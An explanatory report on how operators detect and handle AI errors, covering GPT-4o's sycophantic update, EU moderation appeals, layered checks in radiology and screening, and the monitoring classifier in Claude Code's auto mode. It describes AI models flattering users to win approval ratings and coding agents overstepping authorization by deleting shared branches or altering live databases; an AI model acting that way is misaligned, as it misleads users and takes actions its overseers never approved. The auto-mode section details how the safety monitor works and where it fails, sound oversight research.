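How quickly people discover an AI's mistake depends on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds that code crashes, but someone who follows bad career advice may not find out for years, and even then can't be sure that the advice was to blame. Operators should therefore expect most reports to be about errors that people notice quickly, and shouldn't take a lack of complaints about other subjects as a sign that the AI makes few mistakes there.

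### When users like the mistake

Users have little reason to report an answer that pleases them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

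OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. With favourable numbers, the company released the update despite the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

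User ratings probably also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company used ratings both to train the model and to judge the result. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the good ratings were weak evidence that the testers were wrong.

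OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the user tests look good. One case can't show how often such impressions are right, and OpenAI gives no figures for earlier updates that felt wrong to testers but caused no trouble. But a vague warning can take little work to investigate. Staff could have collected the conversations that bothered testers, worked out what the conversations had in common and built a small test before deciding whether to release the update.

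User feedback did help after the release. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

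### What to do with a flag

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, but the policy allows 30. She brings it back after 45 days, the shop refuses a refund, and she reports the chatbot's answer.

To investigate a customer's complaint about an answer from a shop's chatbot, staff need the answer, her question, the earlier messages, the documents the chatbot retrieved, the model version, the system prompt and the result of every check. The software should save all this when the chatbot answers, because the shop may have changed the model by the time she complains, and asking the question again may not reproduce the error. Staff can also use the record to check whether she misread a correct answer, in which case changing the chatbot could introduce a mistake.

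Someone then has to decide how urgent the case is, based on how much harm the error does, how many people it could affect, whether it is still happening and whether anyone can undo it. The number of reports is a poor guide, because a wrong medicine dose might produce one report while an irritating change of tone produces thousands. The refund error costs each customer no more than the price of their purchase, but the chatbot may be repeating it every hour.

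The shop should therefore limit the harm before it looks for the cause, for example by sending staff all questions about returns. OpenAI changed its system prompt for the same purpose, and the change took effect sooner than the rollback, which needed about a day.

Staff then need to find everyone else who received the wrong answer. Searching the records for "60 days" would miss "two months", so they should also check other answers that drew on the same document or came from the same version of the model. Employees may have copied the error into emails or help pages, which also need correcting. A single report can lead to many corrections, as happened when students appealed against the AI examiner's grades. Restoring an older model is not enough, because people may still be relying on the faulty one's answers.

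The shop should tell the customer what it found and what it changed. If she never hears back, she has little reason to report the next mistake. The shop should also tell the customers who received the same answer but didn't complain, because they may still believe it. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people rarely learn to distrust an unreliable assistant unless someone shows them its errors.

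Staff can then turn the case into a test to run before each release. The test should include several phrasings of the customer's question, each tried more than once, and questions about related rules such as exchanges, because a test that uses only the customer's exact words is too easy to pass. Staff should first run the test on the faulty version to confirm that it fails there. After the April update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

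### Appeals against content moderation in the EU

Large online platforms use automated systems and human moderators to decide which posts, products and accounts break their rules. A person whose post is removed knows what it said and has a reason to complain. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain these decisions and let users appeal them for free.

Users have appealed against 165 million content moderation decisions since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' official reports that, in the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed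 result. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

This rate can be very different from the error rate, though the post describes it as the closest available figure. If the two were the same, SHEIN would be wrong about nearly everything it takes down. The rate covers only decisions that someone appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong.

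Here is an invented platform that removes 100,000 posts, 5% of them wrongly:

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 1,500 (30%) | 1,900 (2%) | 3,400 |
| Restored after appeal | 1,200 (80%) | 95 (5%) | 1,295 |

The platform reverses 38% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of its removals were wrong. If people whose posts broke the rules became twice as likely to appeal, the reversal rate would fall to 26%, even if the quality of the decisions stayed the same. After appeals, 3,800 of the 5,000 wrongly removed posts are still down.

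Real appeals also cover a small share of decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU logged 630 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. Platforms of all kinds, including shops, reversed 17.7 million decisions in the same period. Even if the eight social platforms made all of those reversals, they would equal only 2.8% of the decisions logged. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody re-examined most of the decisions that users accepted.

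A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, either. The platform may restore a post because arguing about it isn't worth the effort. It may also uphold a bad decision, since it is judging its own work. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes better decisions, reviews appeals more strictly or receives more hopeless appeals. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints in those six months, which suggests that hopeless appeals are at least part of the explanation. The figures also combine decisions by people and software, so they can't show how often the software alone is wrong.

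Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. In the second half, 85.5% of their 7,770 decisions about large platforms went against the platform, according to the blog post. These cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals, because users brought only about one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

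The overall reversal rate is also a poor measure of how much harmful content a platform wrongly leaves up, because a scam that no one reports produces no complaint to count. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 cases where people had reported a scam and the platform had left it online. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, found that the content broke platform rules in 86% of them. Those are also selected cases, so platforms don't necessarily get 86% of scam reports wrong.

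People who report illegal content may find it much harder to win an appeal than before. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission, Member of the European Parliament Arimont (2026) cites an investigation by the organisation HateAid, in which 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

The underlying records are also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. X sent almost no records to the EU's public database for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days. The Commission and the platforms discussed data quality at a workshop on 2 December 2026.

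Many people never appeal. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made the right to an independent review "Europe's best-kept-secret". Facebook and Instagram users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The tool also urged them to consult a lawyer first. The European Commission preliminarily found in 2025 that users who appealed to Meta, which owns both platforms, couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence.

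On 30 November 2026, the Commission gave Meta four months to fix these problems. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks and choose a common category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation. Users who appeal will be able to write their reasons and attach up to three files. Meta's reversal rate could then rise even if its first decisions stay the same, because the people reviewing appeals will have evidence they lacked before.

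## Combining checks and people in one system

Appeals and complaints sometimes reveal errors that every automated check missed, and automated checks catch errors that people overlook. Most safeguards therefore have several layers. How much a new layer adds depends on whether it catches different errors from the earlier layers and on what the system does when layers disagree.

### The arithmetic of two checks

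Take the check from the opening example, which misses 20% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs, and add a second check with the same rates. If their misses are independent, both checks miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But checks often fail on the same cases, especially if both rely on language models. When each check has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

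both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.4, this is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%.

In the example, the first check misses 40 of the 200 errors. An independent second check would catch 32 of those, or 80%, but one whose results have a correlation of 0.4 with the first check's would catch only 19, or 48%. The useful figure for a second check, as for a second opinion from a person, is the share of the first check's misses that it catches.

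Two weak checks can also work well together if they catch different errors. Suppose half of a system's errors are malformed outputs and half are false claims. A format check that catches only the malformed outputs and a fact check that catches only the false claims each miss half of the errors, but together they miss none.

The operator also has to choose how to combine the checks' results. If a flag from either check is enough, the system catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Two independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate have a combined rate of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If both checks have to raise a flag, false alarms nearly disappear, but the system misses any error that only one check catches. In the table, the correlation applies to false alarms as well as misses.

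| Per 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Either objects, independent | 192 | 956 | 17% |
| Either objects, correlation 0.4 | 179 | 769 | 19% |
| Both object, independent | 128 | 25 | 84% |
| Both object, correlation 0.4 | 141 | 211 | 40% |

Under the "either" rule, the second check raises about 15 false alarms for each additional mistake it catches, compared with about three for the first, because the first check has already caught most of the easy mistakes.

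Correlation between the checks also weakens the "both" rule. When the checks are independent, a flag from both is strong evidence of an error. At a correlation of 0.4, false alarms rise from 25 to 211 because the same unusual but harmless cases set off both checks.

With three checks, the operator can treat an output as a mistake only when at least two of them flag it. Three independent checks with the same rates would then catch 179 of the 200 mistakes and raise only 71 false alarms, which is better than a single check on both measures. Real panels gain much less. The nine judges, for example, were worth about two independent votes.

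### Which check runs first

When checks run in parallel, each one examines every output, and the user waits only for the slowest. Running them in sequence can save money, since a cheap check can select which outputs the expensive one has to examine. The amount saved depends heavily on which outputs the cheap check selects.

Suppose the first check costs a tenth of a cent per output and the second costs 5 cents. Running both on all 10,000 outputs costs $510. If the second check only has to confirm or dismiss the first check's flags, it examines 650 outputs and the total falls to $42.50. If it has to find errors that the first check missed, it examines the other 9,350 and the total is $477.50. Running the cheap check first therefore saves much more money when the second check filters out false alarms than when it looks for missed errors.

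When the second check only confirms flags, any mistake that the first check misses is never caught. The first check should therefore have a loose threshold. If it caught 95% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would raise almost 2,000 false alarms, too many to tolerate if it were used alone. If an independent second check with the usual rates followed it, the system would catch 152 mistakes and raise only 98 false alarms, at a cost of about $118.

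A lightweight check can also use two thresholds to decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a more resource-intensive check. This works only if the first check is very reliable on the cases it classifies as clear, because nothing checks them again.

### What happens after a flag

The system can try again, fall back on something safer, call a person or stop.

Retrying suits errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as a missing bracket. It is riskier when the model can't do the task at all. If every attempt is wrong and the check misses 20% of errors, the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, assuming the misses are independent. Limiting retries therefore reduces this risk. Each new attempt should also go through every check, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

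A safer default might be a blank field, the last confirmed value or a link to the written policy, but how safe it is depends on the case. Leaving an insurance claim undecided for a day is usually harmless, but it can be serious for someone waiting for surgery. Stopping makes most sense when an agent is about to do something irreversible, provided it leaves the work in a state that someone can continue from.

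When a check fails to run, for example because a fact checker times out, the system can release the output unchecked or hold it until the checker is working. A meeting summary could go out with a note that nobody has verified it, while a payment should wait. The log should record "passed" and "never checked" separately, or an outage will look like a day with unusually few errors.

Finding an error and fixing it are often separate jobs. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied a scientist running experiments with a team of AI agents and found that 59% to 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant.

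The best response also depends on what caused the error. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, build a design around this idea. Both work at the Canadian bank CIBC, and their example is a model that extracts data from documents such as loan applications and contracts. The design has three tiers:

| Tier | What it checks | What it does about a problem |
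|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the model seems unsure or gives different values when asked again | Adjusts the confidence scores or keeps only values on which several runs agree |
| Context | Whether the value fits the description of the field, and whether the reasoning is consistent | Rewrites the prompt or summarises a long document first |
| Data | Whether the value matches other sources and the bank's databases | Retrieves the correct information or trains the model on verified examples |

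After each fix, the system runs the same checks again. If the problem remains, the case goes to the next tier or to a person.

The order of the tiers could be a weakness. In one of the paper's examples, a loan agreement takes effect on March 15, 2024, but the model extracts January 1, 2024. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, the first tier would not flag it. Comparing the date with the agreement would catch the error, but only if the data tier examines every value, not just those the earlier tiers escalate. Looking up a value usually takes little computation, so the bank could check every value this way. Pesaranghader and Li list fewer hallucinations and better accuracy among the benefits of their design, but they report no measured error rates, so the paper illustrates how to organise checks without showing how well they work.

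### A second opinion on brain scans

Radiology has some of the best-documented layered systems. According to a policy brief by Cheuy, Na and colleagues, radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, and many hospitals have few ways to monitor them. These products are usually closed, so a hospital can see the model's answer but not its probabilities or activations.

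*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, built by a team at Stanford, that needs only the answer from the AI it checks. That AI is an FDA-cleared commercial product that reads CT scans of the head and reports whether there is bleeding. The researchers trained five other image models, each with a different architecture, to do the same task. All five read every scan in parallel with the commercial AI, and the software counts how many agree with it.

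Here is how the votes fell on 2,919 past scans:

| | All five agreed with the AI | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| AI was wrong | 138 | 454 |

If the monitor flagged every disagreement, it would catch 77% of the AI's errors but also flag 36% of its correct answers. Fang and colleagues therefore chose stricter rules with the help of radiologists. The monitor advises less confidence if at least three of the five models disagree when the AI reports a bleed, or if all five disagree when it reports no bleed. It advises more confidence if all five agree with the AI, and no change otherwise.

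All six models were wrong on 138 scans. The researchers describe this as a small share of the scans, and it is under 5%, but it accounts for 23% of the AI's 592 errors. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding or something that looked like blood, such as a calcium deposit or a tumour.

The counts also imply that the commercial AI missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test. In 117 of those cases, all five models also detected no bleed. The rule for "no bleed" answers is so strict that it would flag only about a fifth of the missed bleeds, judging by the published accuracy gains. In a hospital where 15% of patients have a bleed, the rule would flag about 13 missed bleeds and raise about 13 false alarms per 1,000 "no bleed" answers. Where 5% have one, it would flag about 4 missed bleeds and raise about 14 false alarms.

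Fang and colleagues conclude that flagging "no bleed" answers is worthwhile only when brain bleeds are common, at around 30% of patients. They compare the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, which treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. Under the formula for escalation, 14 extra looks to find four missed bleeds could easily be worthwhile.

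The case for flagging "bleed" answers is stronger. If only 5% of patients have a bleed, fewer than half of the AI's "bleed" answers would be right. Correcting the flagged ones would raise the accuracy of "bleed" answers by 38%, to about 63%, with very few false alarms.

All these gains are simulated, because no radiologist used the monitor in the study. The calculation assumes that radiologists correct every flagged error. If they corrected half, the gain would be half as large. The study also couldn't measure what radiologists do when the monitor indicates that they should be more confident. In the test set, 12% of the "no bleed" answers with full agreement were wrong. At the hospital's overall bleed rate of 17%, about 3% would be wrong, but the researchers are particularly concerned that a radiologist who has just seen six models agree may look less carefully for a faint bleed.

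In the same test, error detection improved as the team went from one model to four, and a fifth added little on one of the two measures. The team trained the models on up to 18,370 labelled scans, and most of the benefit came from about the first 10,000. Few hospitals have that many labelled scans for each product they use. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that the same laboratory has since trained a monitor on its own scans and written reports, without structured labels.

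### Breast screening in Germany

Germany's breast-screening programme was a layered system before it used AI. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays separately. If either one sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. The programme uses this "either" rule to find possible cancers and the meeting to remove false alarms. Among 461,818 women at 12 sites, 54,337 cases went to a meeting, 19,330 women were called back and 2,881 had cancer.

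*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding an AI with two thresholds. The AI confidently classifies exams below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious, while radiologists decide the exams in between.

A model that is worse than a radiologist on average can still be better on the cases it is confident about. On past exams from two sites that the AI had not seen in training, the AI alone caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and raised more false alarms. But when the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and the radiologist read the rest, they caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, and their false-alarm rate was one point lower. The AI correctly classified 63% of exams as normal, and radiologists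 would no longer have to read those.

This simulation assumed that the AI's confident decisions always stood. The study also included only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show how the combination would handle cancers that both radiologists had missed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) then followed a version of the system in daily use from July 2021 to February 2023. This version was more cautious than the simulated one. The AI tagged 57% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious exams normal, a "safety net" showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Because the alert appeared only after the radiologist had decided, it couldn't anchor their first reading.

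Among the 260,739 women whose exams at least one radiologist read with the AI, the safety net worked like this:

| | Exams |
|---|---|
| AI found the exam highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, while the simulation had assumed they would accept all of them. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a good yield for a second look at exams that a specialist had just called normal. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The 1,156 rejected alerts may also have included cancers, but screening results can't show how many.

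After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of exams differed. More than half of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread and may never do so. Vara, the company that makes the AI, took part in both German studies.

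The effect of the "normal" tags is harder to judge. Radiologists found 20 cancers in exams with this tag that the AI alone would have missed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams without a tag or an alert, which saves time but may also mean that they looked less carefully. Radiologists who could see the tags found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams that the software considered normal, compared with 2.3 in the group without AI support, where the software computed the tags but didn't show them. Because the numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, this is only weak evidence of automation bias.

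Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in actual use, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

### Letting the AI decide alone

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch design that goes further and lets the AI make some final decisions. For each exam, the AI estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is low, the AI decides whether to call the woman back. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

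The separate estimate seems to distinguish easy cases from hard ones well. The AI's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would read more of their exams. The AI alone would make 19% of the decisions to call women back, though most women in screening programmes prefer at least one radiologist to read their exam.

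The Dutch result comes from a simulation using past exams. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Swedish and Danish systems that have been used with real patients. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe another simulation from Norway.

| | Evidence | Who reads the exams | Cancers found | Reading work saved |
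|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Trial with real patients | One radiologist with AI for about 90% | 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 | 44% |
| Denmark | Real use | Radiologists with AI | 8.2 per 1,000, compared with 7.0 | 34% |
| Netherlands | Simulated | AI alone for 38%, two radiologists for the rest | 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 | 38% |
| Norway | Simulated | Radiologists read only exams the AI rates as high-risk | 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed | About 70% |

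In Sweden, Denmark and Germany, radiologists stayed involved in reading the exams. The good results from real use therefore support using AI as an extra check, and using it to replace one of two readers for most exams. They are much weaker evidence for having AI read exams that no person sees.

A threshold that works on past exams may also need to change once the system is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran on current cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the exams differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A system that lets AI decide clear cases alone is especially vulnerable, because a bad threshold immediately changes final decisions.

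### A newsroom where people check everything

Some organisations have a person check every output so that no case goes unread. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how this works at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before the journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor checks them too.

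In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This reduces the number of bad suggestions that journalists read, but we can't work out the second model's precision or catch rate without knowing how many rejections were right or how many bad suggestions passed.

The regional paper Bergens Tidende uses AI to write short versions of finished stories. Its development editor estimates that the reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check one, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten AI versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. At the slow end, the two checks take about as long as writing the text by hand, so most of the time saved depends on the reporter checking quickly.

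Trattner argues that reporters can check summaries quickly because they wrote the original story and already know what a correct summary should include. This fits the programming experiment in which people missed errors because they didn't test the right requirement. The same rule would take far longer to follow in an office where the reviewer first has to read a long document. The newsroom figures are estimates from people who run the system, and both Bergens Tidende and VG's owner help fund Trattner's research centre. The newspaper's staff know of no critical mistake published this way, but they would know only about mistakes that someone noticed.

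### When nothing raises a flag

Most operators can't afford to have someone check everything, so they have to decide how much time to spend on cases that no check has flagged. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates this choice for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. People make the errors in this case, not an AI, such as when caseworkers miscalculate a benefit or applicants leave out some of their income, but the problem of choosing which cases to review is the same.

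From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. The study uses federal audit records, which show the errors in a sample of real cases, to compare three ways of reviewing cases before payment:

- **Risk ranking:** a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of error. Reviewers search the riskiest ones, taking 10 minutes for each part of a case, such as earned income, with a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
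- **AI flags:** a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. It catches 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real. Reviewers take five minutes per flag and correct 80% of the real errors.
- **Both:** reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search the cases that have no flags.

The language model is hypothetical, and all these rates are assumptions. Its main limitation is that it can only check what is in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, there is no discrepancy to flag, but a reviewer who searches the case may still find the missing income.

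The table shows how many of the 27 states and districts that start at or above the 6% limit would get below it:

| | AI flags only | Risk ranking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can recognise fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors, down from 80% | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors, down from 80% | 17 | 25 | 24 |

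In California, AI flags alone bring errors below the limit with about a tenth of the staff time that risk ranking needs. But in Massachusetts, the error rate would still be too high after reviewers had checked every flagged case. Combining the flags with a search of the unflagged cases solves this problem. It also makes the system less dependent on a strong AI, since even if the AI could recognise much less, the combined method would bring errors below the limit in only one fewer state.

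In the typical state where both methods succeed, risk ranking alone costs about seven times as much as the combined method. That figure depends on the assumption that checking a flag is faster and more reliable than searching. If an ordinary search succeeded 80% of the time, the ratio would fall to 2.8. The costs exclude building the AI system. The audit records also understate most states' error rates, so the limit is easier to reach in the simulation than it would be in practice.

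The last row of the table shows that when reviewers often fail to correct flagged errors, the combined method succeeds in fewer places than risk ranking without AI. This happens because reviewers check only the flag in a flagged case and don't search the rest, even if the flag was false or the case contains other errors.

Chohlas-Wood also tried letting reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. All 27 places then got below the limit, including Washington, D.C., which had narrowly missed it in the main version, but the reviews cost more in most places. An operator reviewing AI-written reports faces the same choice between checking only the flagged parts and searching the rest. If a check flags one doubtful figure and the reviewer looks only at that figure, any other mistake in the report will go out with a person's approval.

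## A deployed example in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines several of these layers. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so a wrong step can delete work or change a live system within seconds. It originally asked the user for permission before most edits and commands. In March 2026 Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a second language model that allows or blocks actions) does most of the reviewing. Auto mode is now the default for interactive use. Outside researchers who tested it got much worse results than Anthropic did in its own tests.

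### Approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The high approval rates therefore don't prove that users were careless.

Many users found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run every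 command beginning with "python". Without an automated check, then, many users would realistically have no check at all.

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents made ordinary mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. The company distinguishes honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test one, from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overeagerness as a problem of authorization rather than capability, since an agent can finish its task and still do damage through reasonable-looking steps that nobody authorized.

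### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies its checks in a fixed order, and most actions never reach the classifier:

1. **Rules.** The user's own rules come first, and they can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Actions that only read or search pass automatically. Auto mode suspends rules as broad as "allow anything in Python".
2. **Project edits.** Changes to files inside the project folder also pass, apart from a few protected files. Version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so the user can inspect these edits later and undo them.
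3. **The classifier.** Almost everything else goes here, including shell commands and requests to other systems.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Without the results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. When Anthropic included both explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. With only the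 actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, pause auto mode and bring back the permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Runs with no user to ask originally ended at the limit, but under the rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

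How often the prompts return depends heavily on the work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false blocks. At 37%, the rate in one of the tests below, three false blocks in a row would trigger a pause after about 30 harmless actions on average, if the errors were independent. A pause is a sensible time to ask the user, who knows what the request meant.

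### What the second stage gains and loses

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

These figures imply that the second stage dismissed about 95% of the first stage's false flags and about 11% of its correct ones.

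That is a good trade if overeager actions are rare. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are overeager. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and block 40 harmless actions. Adding the second stage therefore lets one more overeager action through but blocks about 810 fewer harmless ones, and precision, the share of blocked actions that are overeager, rises from 1% to 17%. If a single missed action could destroy a company's database, though, the operator might prefer to use the first stage alone.

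The miss rates are much less certain than the false-alarm rates, since 17% of 52 is only nine actions. (A rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The test set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. But it had wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, the user had written "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing, or in other cases had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

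This may be why the reasoning stage misses more than the quick one. A model that has to decide whether a flag is justified will look for signs of consent, and a long session usually contains something that looks like consent. The classifier's instructions already treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. Anthropic tried rewording them further but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

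Whether "clean up" includes a force-push depends on what the user meant, so better knowledge of software would help little here. Some dangers, however, are hidden. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that `make clean` can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show.

Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs its own approval.

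### The comparison with paid testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

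Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, so the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people. The classifier would have caught 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved.

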